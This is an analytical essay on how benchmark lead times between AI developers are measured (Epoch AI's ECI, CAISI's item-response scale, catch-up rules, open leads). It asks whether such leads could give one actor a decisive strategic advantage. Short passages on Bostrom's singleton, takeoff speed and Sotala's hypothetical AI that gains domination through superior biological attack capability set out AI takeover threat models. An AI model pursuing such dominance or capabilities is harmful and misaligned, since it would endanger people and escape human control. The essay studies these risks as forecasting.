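# Benchmark lead times between AI developers as evidence on decisive strategic advantage

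## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish test scores for their models, and outsiders use those scores to work out who is ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks.

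Philosophers and forecasters have long considered the possibility that one project could get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to this scenario and called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). If rivals match each leading model's benchmark scores within months, and the lead changes every few weeks, it seems less likely that any developer or state could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. But a lead of a few months may be worth far more at one point in a technology's history than at another.

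### Who is competing

A handful of companies lead American AI development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They mostly sell access to their best models over the internet without releasing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in early September 2026, with Meta third among the companies. The frontier is the most capable model publicly known at a given date. In Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese laboratories, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Qwen team at Alibaba, trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

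The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual design of an AI model as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The finished model is therefore a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or train it further. Some developers give this file away for anyone to download, and they cannot take it back afterwards. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

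Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese (Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026), but the French company Mistral also publishes weights, and Swiss institutions published those of their model Apertus. Because the open-weight and Chinese groups only partly overlap, a lag measured for one can't be assumed to apply to the other. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026.

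### Training computation, benchmarks and reasoning models

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they run it through a very large amount of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, more carefully chosen data and with feedback on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations could be the first to reach a new AI capability.

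A good part of that money buys training computation, often shortened to "compute": the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out during training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. (The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. The figure for a training run is a plain total.) A standard rule of thumb for language models gets the total from two quantities:

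C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of weights used to process each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the summary of the safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

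Training computation is a better measure of the effort put into a model than of the model's ability, since better methods get more from the same number of operations. Researchers therefore use benchmarks to measure ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified of programming problems, and FrontierMath of difficult mathematics problems. Because the tasks stay the same, a score from March can be compared with a score from November, at least if the testers ran both models under the same conditions. Researchers can then use the scores to date when one developer caught up with another.

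Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, though. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, an older collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, so it can no longer separate the good models from the better ones. Some models have also had test questions in their training data, which inflates their results. Artificial Analysis keeps part of its material private to make that kind of gaming harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that systems often do better in controlled tests than in practical use. It also calls their abilities "jagged", because the same system can excel at hard problems and fail at easy ones. Any single number for a model, including the ECI, averages over that unevenness.

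The introduction of reasoning models matters a great deal for the record of leads. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning means rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and it works especially well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The safety report illustrates the difference between reasoning and ordinary models with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" and justified it fluently. A reasoning model went through the clues one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

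OpenAI released the first such models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In Epoch AI's analysis, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Long chains of steps also use computation every time someone runs the model, so the training run's FLOP count no longer accounts for all the computation behind a score.

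### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom defines a DSA as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [a project] to achieve complete world domination", a definition Kaj Sotala quotes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. The richest or best-armed actor does not have a DSA if the others, acting together, could still resist it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a rough estimate of the advantage required in a dissenting note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

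What counts as a decisive strategic advantage also depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Historical cases are also hard to judge. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after it built the atomic bomb, if it had been willing to attack Soviet cities immediately and keep attacking. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it.

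Grace points out that all the copies of one AI system might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a DSA, because different companies, governments and individuals might control the copies and use them for their own ends. She notes that new technologies usually turn out this way. A DSA requires one actor to control the capability and be able to use it as a unit. Sotala, by contrast, suggests that a fairly narrow advantage might be enough. He imagines an AI system whose skill at biological attack exceeds the world's defences, and which is moderately skilled at logistics and production, so that it can rebuild afterwards. Such a system would not need to be vastly more intelligent than people in general.

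An actor with a DSA could use it to set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

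A DSA need not lead to a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it. A singleton could also form without a DSA, for instance if a war or another catastrophe built broad support for a world authority, or if a single moral code spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. People who fear that an AI race will end in domination usually mean that someone will gain a DSA and use it.

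A unipolar future is one in which a single actor controls what happens, and a multipolar future is one in which several actors hold comparable power. A multipolar future need not be peaceful or fair, since it could consist of a few armed blocs, each with its own advanced AI.

### Takeoff speed

Bostrom's case for taking a DSA seriously leans on how fast AI might improve once it reaches roughly human level. The takeoff is the period from that point to radical superintelligence, far beyond any human ability. Grace's companion post *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out his three speeds:

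| Takeoff | Length |
|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months or years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

(A takeoff of several weeks falls between two of the labels, which are rough in any case.) Behind the speeds stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is constant and a steady effort comes from outside the system, intelligence rises linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, the rise is exponential, and steeper still if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. He expected money and attention to increase sharply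 around human level and the feedback to begin at crossover, and he thought recalcitrance might well drop. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

Grace was not convinced, and her example shows how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working time, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next round of improvements arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect. For an explosion, a project would have to supply most of what goes into its own progress, and Grace thought the chapter gave too few quantities to establish that an AI project would soon do so.

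### When a lead of months would matter

Benchmark lead times (the months between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching the same level) are evidence about decisive strategic advantage only if several conditions hold. The scores have to track abilities that would actually confer power, and the best models have to be public, or the real lead could be longer than the measured one. The lead also has to be compared with the pace of progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observes that what counts is the gap in capability, since there is no finish line that the United States could win by crossing a week before China. Bostrom compared the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a historical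 comparison. He judged that a great power 30 years ahead of the others in the industrial age could have taken over the world, so a lead of three years should be enough if events ran 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (less than four months) if they ran 100 times faster. Leads would also have to keep behaving as they do now, but IAPS describes how a small lead could expand rapidly once a single group has automated AI research. If the scores are misleading or the pace changes, leads could look short until one actor became dominant. Finally, the leader has to be able to turn better AI into power over rivals who will resist, or even a long lead might not make it dominant.

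## How a lead is measured in months

The first AI developer to reach a benchmark score is the first mover, and one that reaches the same score soon after is a fast follower. The lead time is the number of months between those two events, which is also the follower's lag. The score gap is the difference between the two developers' best scores on a single date. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lead time is a horizontal distance and the score gap is a vertical one.

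### Lead time and score gap

The pace of progress connects the two distances. As a rough rule, with the lead time in years:

lead time ≈ score gap ÷ yearly rise in the leader's score

Suppose the leader's score on the ECI rises by 6 points a year, roughly the pace for models without reasoning training. A follower that trails by 5 points is then about 10 months behind. If the leader's score rises by 14 points a year, the pace since reasoning models appeared, a follower that trails by 7 points is 6 months behind. The lead time is 4 months shorter even though the score gap is 2 points wider, because the leader gains more points each month.

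The opposite happened in the autumn of 2023, when China's score gap shrank but its lag in months grew. In the table of scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, GPT-4 has 125.96 points. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released in late September 2023, has 112.37, and Yi-34B, which the Chinese company 01.AI released five weeks later, has 117.40. The gap therefore fell from almost 14 points to less than 9. The best American model in the table from before GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 is Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.32. Both Chinese models were therefore better than every earlier American model in the table, but worse than every model at the American frontier since that date. The lag was measured from 14 March for both, so it grew from about six and a half months to more than seven and a half.

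Judging whether a developer has a decisive strategic advantage requires both the lead time and the score gap. The lead time is how long the leader has before somebody else can do the same things, while the score gap is closer to how much more the leader can do in the meantime.

### Putting unlike tests on one scale

Raw percentage scores are a poor measure of a lead because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it 3 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 100%) and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). A simple average of such gaps would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind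 it included.

CAISI gets around this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has one capability level, θ (theta), each task has one difficulty level, δ (delta), and the chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

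The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. One unit above the difficulty, its chance is 73%, and three units above, 95%. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow an even simpler rule:

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

An extra unit of capability therefore multiplies the odds of success on every task by e, about 2.7. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them jointly by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A model gets a high θ if it solves tasks that most other models fail, and a task gets a high δ if only strong models solve it.

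CAISI then sets the scale so that 200 points correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5's predicted chance is 93%. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 58%, and if DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%. The same gap in capability therefore appears as 48 percentage points on a hard test and 9 on an easy one, which is why two models can appear tied on an old benchmark such as MMLU even when one has a real lead.

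A fit of this kind can handle missing results. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, has no ARC-AGI-2 result in the evaluation because of a technical fault, but CAISI could still place it at 749 points from its other results. CAISI had to decide for itself which abilities matter. It chose five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted them equally, along with the benchmarks within each. It committed to the list of benchmarks before it had the results.

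The ECI works in much the same way, except that its basic unit is a whole benchmark where CAISI's is a single task. An independent blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the numbers that Epoch AI estimates. Every model has a capability. Every benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50% on it, and also a slope, which is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to a change in capability. In the notation above, this amounts to

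expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope is the main addition. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small improvement in the model moves the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models of similar strength well. Anthropic has adopted a version of the same index, and scaling01 uses it for a quick check. From the capability of Claude 3 Opus and the difficulty of GPQA Diamond, the formula predicts a score slightly below 50%, and the model scored 50.4%.

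The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. In both of the Epoch AI tables used here, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, so the scale is evidently fixed by those two models. An ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them, and it can't be compared directly with a CAISI point.

With either method, a single score can hide the fact that a follower has caught up in one field but is still far behind in another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, but on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Its ECI score averages over this difference, and so does any lag that an analyst calculates from the score.

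### When a follower counts as having caught up

Two models almost never get exactly the same score, and each developer releases a new model only every few weeks or months. Measuring a lead in months therefore requires a rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

In its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within 1 ECI point. It first lists the models that were the best from their country on release, and drops the first model on each list because it was probably not at the true frontier. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last day when the best American model was no better. The time between the two days is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average lag over all days.

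The daily lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops, so a plot of it over time has a sawtooth shape. The longest lag, 14 months, came after GPT-4's release, because no Chinese model matched it until May 2024. An average over days gives such long waits more weight than an average over models, which would count GPT-4 once, like any other model.

For its comparison of open-weight and closed models in May 2026, Epoch AI used a statistical test in place of the fixed margin. The test relies on the bootstrap, a standard way of finding out how much an estimate depends on the luck of the data:

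1. Epoch AI draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with repeats allowed, and fits the whole index again. It does this many times, so every model ends up with many slightly different scores.
2. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and compares it with each earlier frontier model, always within the same refitted index.
3. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these comparisons, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.
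4. The lag for the day runs back to the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that the open-weight model had caught up with in this sense.

The comparison has to stay within one refitted index so that shared error cancels out. A random draw can push several models' scores up or down together.

This test is generous to the follower, because an open-weight model that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as level. Patchy testing can also shorten the measured lag, because a model's score varies more between draws when there is less data on it, which makes 5% easier to reach. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The stricter rule fits the pace of the frontier better, since the average score gap over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.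 Four months is still the right figure for someone who wants to know when the leader stopped being clearly ahead.

A simpler method is to pick a threshold score in advance, such as 140 on the ECI, and note when each group first reaches it. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the first American model above 140 was OpenAI's o1, on 17 December 2024. The first Chinese one was the updated DeepSeek-R1, on 28 May 2025, a lag of 5.4 months. But the original R1, from 20 January 2025, scored 139.86, so a threshold of 139.5 would give a lag of 1.1 months. Half a point is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these scores (the interval for the original R1 runs from 137.43 to 145.18), so a result from one threshold deserves little trust. Averaging the lags from several thresholds would be safer.

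A fourth approach compares trends instead of matching individual models. CAISI uses least squares to fit a separate trend line to the scores of each country's frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines, which CAISI put at about eight months. A direct comparison gave a similar answer, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

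scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't depend on which neighbouring model an analyst picks. Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models on his preliminary estimate of its ECI score: GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March.

 

The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker of those models and 4.4 months counting from the stronger. The fitted lines give 6.1 months, above both figures, because each line is based on years of releases and one unusually good model hardly moves it. That is useful if the model was a fluke, but misleading if it marked a real change of pace. The result also depends on the shape of curve the analyst chooses to fit.

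The choice of index can matter more than any of these rules. By the same blogger's calculation, Kimi K3 is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, or 2.9 months behind by the trend lines. According to the blogger, agent tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese developers have done well, make up 58% of that index. If extended, its trend lines cross in late 2027, with China ahead afterwards, while those on the ECI never cross.

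### Looking back and looking ahead

Most published lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. An analyst can calculate the backward-looking gap as soon as the scores are available, but must either forecast the forward-looking gap or wait for the follower to reach that level. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same constant rate, but they differ when the leader makes a sudden jump.

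Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026, was such a jump. It had no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated one of about 161. Kimi K3 was far below this, so Mythos Preview did not change its backward-looking lag, which still ran back to February or March. Mythos Preview did affect the forward-looking gap, because the Chinese trend line does not reach 161 until March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The steeper individual trends for Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach it after about 8.6 and 8.8 months. These figures are extrapolated from a few releases and assume that the estimate for Mythos Preview is correct.

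The difference matters a great deal for a decisive strategic advantage. If a developer released a model tomorrow that scored 30 points above every other model, the score gap would jump at once, but its rivals' backward-looking lag would be the same the day after the release as the day before. The lag would then grow by one day per day, as the lag behind GPT-4 did in 2023. Someone who tracked only backward-looking lags would therefore notice late that a leader had pulled far ahead.

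A model's lead time is a forward-looking gap that has closed, so it is known only once a follower has caught up. Long leads are the most likely to be still open when an average is calculated, so leaving out open leads makes followers look faster than they are. Suppose followers matched one model after three months and another after five, and a third model is still unmatched after 10. The average of the closed leads is four months. Counting the open lead as 10 months raises the average to six, which is still too low because the third lead isn't over. Statisticians face the same problem in survival studies when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It is more accurate to report an open lead as a minimum, which in this example is 10 months.

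OpenAI's o3 was an open lead of this kind in the comparison of the United States and China. Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had yet surpassed it, although the table included models from mid-December 2025, eight months after o3's release. The problem is smaller for a day-by-day average, because an unmatched model adds to the lag every day it stays unmatched, but a very recent jump has had few days to affect the average.

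### The lead of OpenAI's o3

Different rules can give very different leads for the same model, as o3 shows. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. It scores 147.27 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, so a follower needs at least 146.27 to come within one point. No scored Chinese or open-weight model reached that level before December 2025. The closest was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July, at 145.81. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one point on 1 December 2025, with 146.46, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was the first to pass o3, with 148.22 on 27 January 2026. All three models are both Chinese and open-weight, so these dates apply to either group.

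| Start of the count | To DeepSeek-V3.2 (within one point) | To Kimi K2.5 (higher score) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o3 | 7.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Announcement of o3 | 11.4 months | 13.2 months |

The release is the better starting point for most purposes. The score in the table belongs to the April version, so counting from the December announcement means assuming that OpenAI already had a model of the same ability then. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI presumably also had their models for some time before publishing them, so a count from OpenAI's announcement to their releases includes the time OpenAI kept its model private but not the time they kept theirs private. But if the question is how long OpenAI had something that nobody else had, a count from the release could be too short.

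Epoch AI's day-by-day method gives a lower figure than any in the table. It counts from the last day on which the American frontier was no better than the follower. The frontier stayed within one point of DeepSeek-V3.2's score until OpenAI released o3-pro (148.13) on 10 June 2025, so the lag on 1 December was 5.7 months. The 5% rule might shorten o3's lead further. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 142.32 to 152.99, overlaps heavily with o3's, 144.19 to 154.26. If Alibaba's model passed the rule's test, o3's lead would have lasted little more than three months. The overlap doesn't show whether it passed, because the test requires the paired results from each refitted index.

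Some possible followers are also missing. MiniMax-M2, a Chinese open-weight model from October 2025, has no ECI score in the table, so it could not have ended o3's lead whatever its ability. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. In the older table, from the comparison of the United States and China, o3 has 146.76 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.60, a gap of 2.16 points. By May 2026 the gap had fallen to 0.81 points. As a result, a lead that was still open in the older table now counts as having closed after seven and a half months, on a date earlier than that table's latest entries.

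## Lead times among the leading American developers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other American developer had a better model on the ECI until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's lead over its American rivals was thus 352 days, or 11.6 months, compared with 14 months over Chinese developers. GPT-4 scores 126.19 in Epoch AI's table of September 2026. The best American rival of 2023 was Anthropic's Claude Instant, from August, which scores 121.07. Google's PaLM 2-L, from May, scores 114.72, and Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July, scores 113.57.

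The length of this lead is uncertain. Claude 3 Opus has 126.51 points, only a third of a point more than GPT-4, whose 90% interval runs from 120.78 to 130.06. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 has 121.92, and Claude Instant, which Anthropic sold as its cheaper model, scores higher than Claude 2. These oddities suggest that 2023 scores could be off by several points. If GPT-4 was about as good as its June update, Anthropic caught up after five months. If its true score was close to 130, no American rival caught up until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after 15 months.

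### Who has held the lead since

Many of the 17 changes of lead that The Decoder reported were from one OpenAI model to another. The September scores also show 17 leaders through June 2026. On those scores, the lead moved between developers only nine times, and a new OpenAI model replaced an older one the other eight times.

| Developer | Leading models | Lead began | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
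| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 to 128.80 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 to 142.67 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.63 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 to 150.29 | 216 |
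| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 to 161.71 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | at least 84 (to 1 September) |

(Epoch AI's September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later, which would lengthen OpenAI's run before it and shorten Google's.)

The median of seven weeks at the top therefore measures how long individual models led. OpenAI as a company held the lead on 662 of the 831 days (80%) between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Its longest unbroken lead after GPT-4 lasted 216 days, from the release of o3 to that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google led twice, for a total of 45 days.

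Small revisions to the scores can change this history. Epoch AI had no score for GPT-5.2 Pro in an earlier edition of the index, and Gemini 3 Pro was still two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the edition used to count the 17 changes, Claude Fable 5 was 0.29 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. With those scores, OpenAI's last run would not have ended in June, and by mid-July it would have been the longest since GPT-4. In that edition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also beat the standing leader on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day and it scored 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change at the top, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

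OpenAI regained the overall lead from Anthropic in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI researcher Lee gives it 166 points, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On versions of the index restricted to one field, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164.

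Anthropic retook the overall lead about two months later, the 11th change of lead between developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, while Astra's score was by then 169. Epoch AI had just adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) presents in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method can estimate the probability that one model is better than another. By that method Astra, the previous record holder, was 99% likely to be more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

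The five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's September trend line, if extended, reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range that ends just below 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the predicted range. This comparison is loose because the new method moved scores by about one point on average, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is a single data point. The lead was two days old when they wrote, so it was too early to tell how long it would last.

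### How long each rival took to catch up

OpenAI had long runs at the top because it had a better model ready by the time rivals caught up with the previous one. Anthropic took 56 days to come within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, for example. To separate the time rivals took to match a model from the effect of OpenAI's newer releases, the next table gives, for six OpenAI models, the months until each American rival released a model within one ECI point, the margin Epoch AI used for China. "Over" marks a lead that was still open on 1 September 2026.

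| OpenAI model | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 5.5 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 2.8 | over 5.9 | over 5.9 | over 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 1.5 | over 4.3 | over 4.3 | over 4.3 |

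(Google's 7.1 months for o3 is a near miss. Its June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 0.22 points short of the margin, and would otherwise have counted after 1.6 months.)

At least one rival matched each model within three and a half months. The fastest was Anthropic for o1, xAI for o3, Google for GPT-5, and Anthropic again for the last three models. For each of the first four models, the slowest rival to match it took between eight and 16 months. The headline lead is the time the quickest competitor took, so it depends a good deal on how many strong competitors there are. In 2026 there seem to be fewer. Without Anthropic, GPT-5.4 Pro would have gone almost six months without an American equal, and possibly much longer. One equal keeps a leader from being alone at the frontier, but it is a weaker safeguard than four because that one company could fall behind or merge with the leader.

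Another way to compare developers is to use the straight line that Epoch AI fits to the frontier models since September 2024. Each developer's best score corresponds to a date on that line, and the time since that date is its lag. Meta's Llama 4 scored too low to be on the line at all, so its lag runs from 12 September 2024, when o1-mini took the frontier past that level. Between April 2025 and August 2026, the extremes were:

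| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3 ahead of the line (April 2026) | 3.9 (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | 0.4 ahead of the line (June 2026) | 6.5 (September 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.4 (April 2025) | 8.3 (August 2026) |
| xAI | 1.7 (July 2025) | 9.3 (July 2026) |
| Meta | 5.9 (April 2026) | 18.8 (April 2026) |

An error of two points in a score shifts a lag by 1.7 months, so the decimals mean little, but the differences between the developers are large enough to remain despite such an error. Meta's longest and shortest lags both fall in April because its lag peaked just before it released a new model that month. Google and xAI were both further behind in the summer of 2026 than at any earlier point in the period. Google's lag could partly reflect which models it chose to release, since all its models in the table after Gemini 3.1 Pro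 in February come from its smaller lines, such as Flash.

### Whether money and computation are enough

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. In December 2024 its highest-scoring model, Grok-2, had 130.76 points, almost 12 fewer than OpenAI's o1. Grok 3 reached 139.07 in April 2025, and Grok 4 reached 146.91 in July, 0.6 points behind the leader, o3-pro. By then xAI was a little over two years old and had more or less caught up with the frontier.

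xAI seems to have used an enormous amount of computation to get close to the lead with Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI for a model that came out a month earlier and scored three points lower. xAI did not stay close. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored 149.16, less than the 152.09 of Grok 4.20 two months before. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 156.15, when the leading model had 162.48.

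Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, fell further behind the frontier. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.97 points when Meta released it in July 2024, only one point behind the leader. A little over eight months later, Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.03 and was 11.6 points behind. Reasoning training explains much of this gap, because the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had it and Llama 4 didn't. But Llama 4 Maverick was still 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning training, which scored 137.63.

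A lack of computation doesn't explain the shortfall either, at least for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Scout with 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Twelve days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an update of its V3 model that scored 6.5 points higher than Scout, though it was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The scores don't show why Meta's model was worse, but common explanations are poor technical decisions and the way Meta organised its research.

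Other wealthy companies have done no better. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 123.85 in December 2024, less than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others train on, released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It scored 143.11, a level Google had passed in March 2025. Both companies may have been aiming for cheap or freely available models, so they are weaker examples than Meta, which had been close to the frontier before it fell behind.

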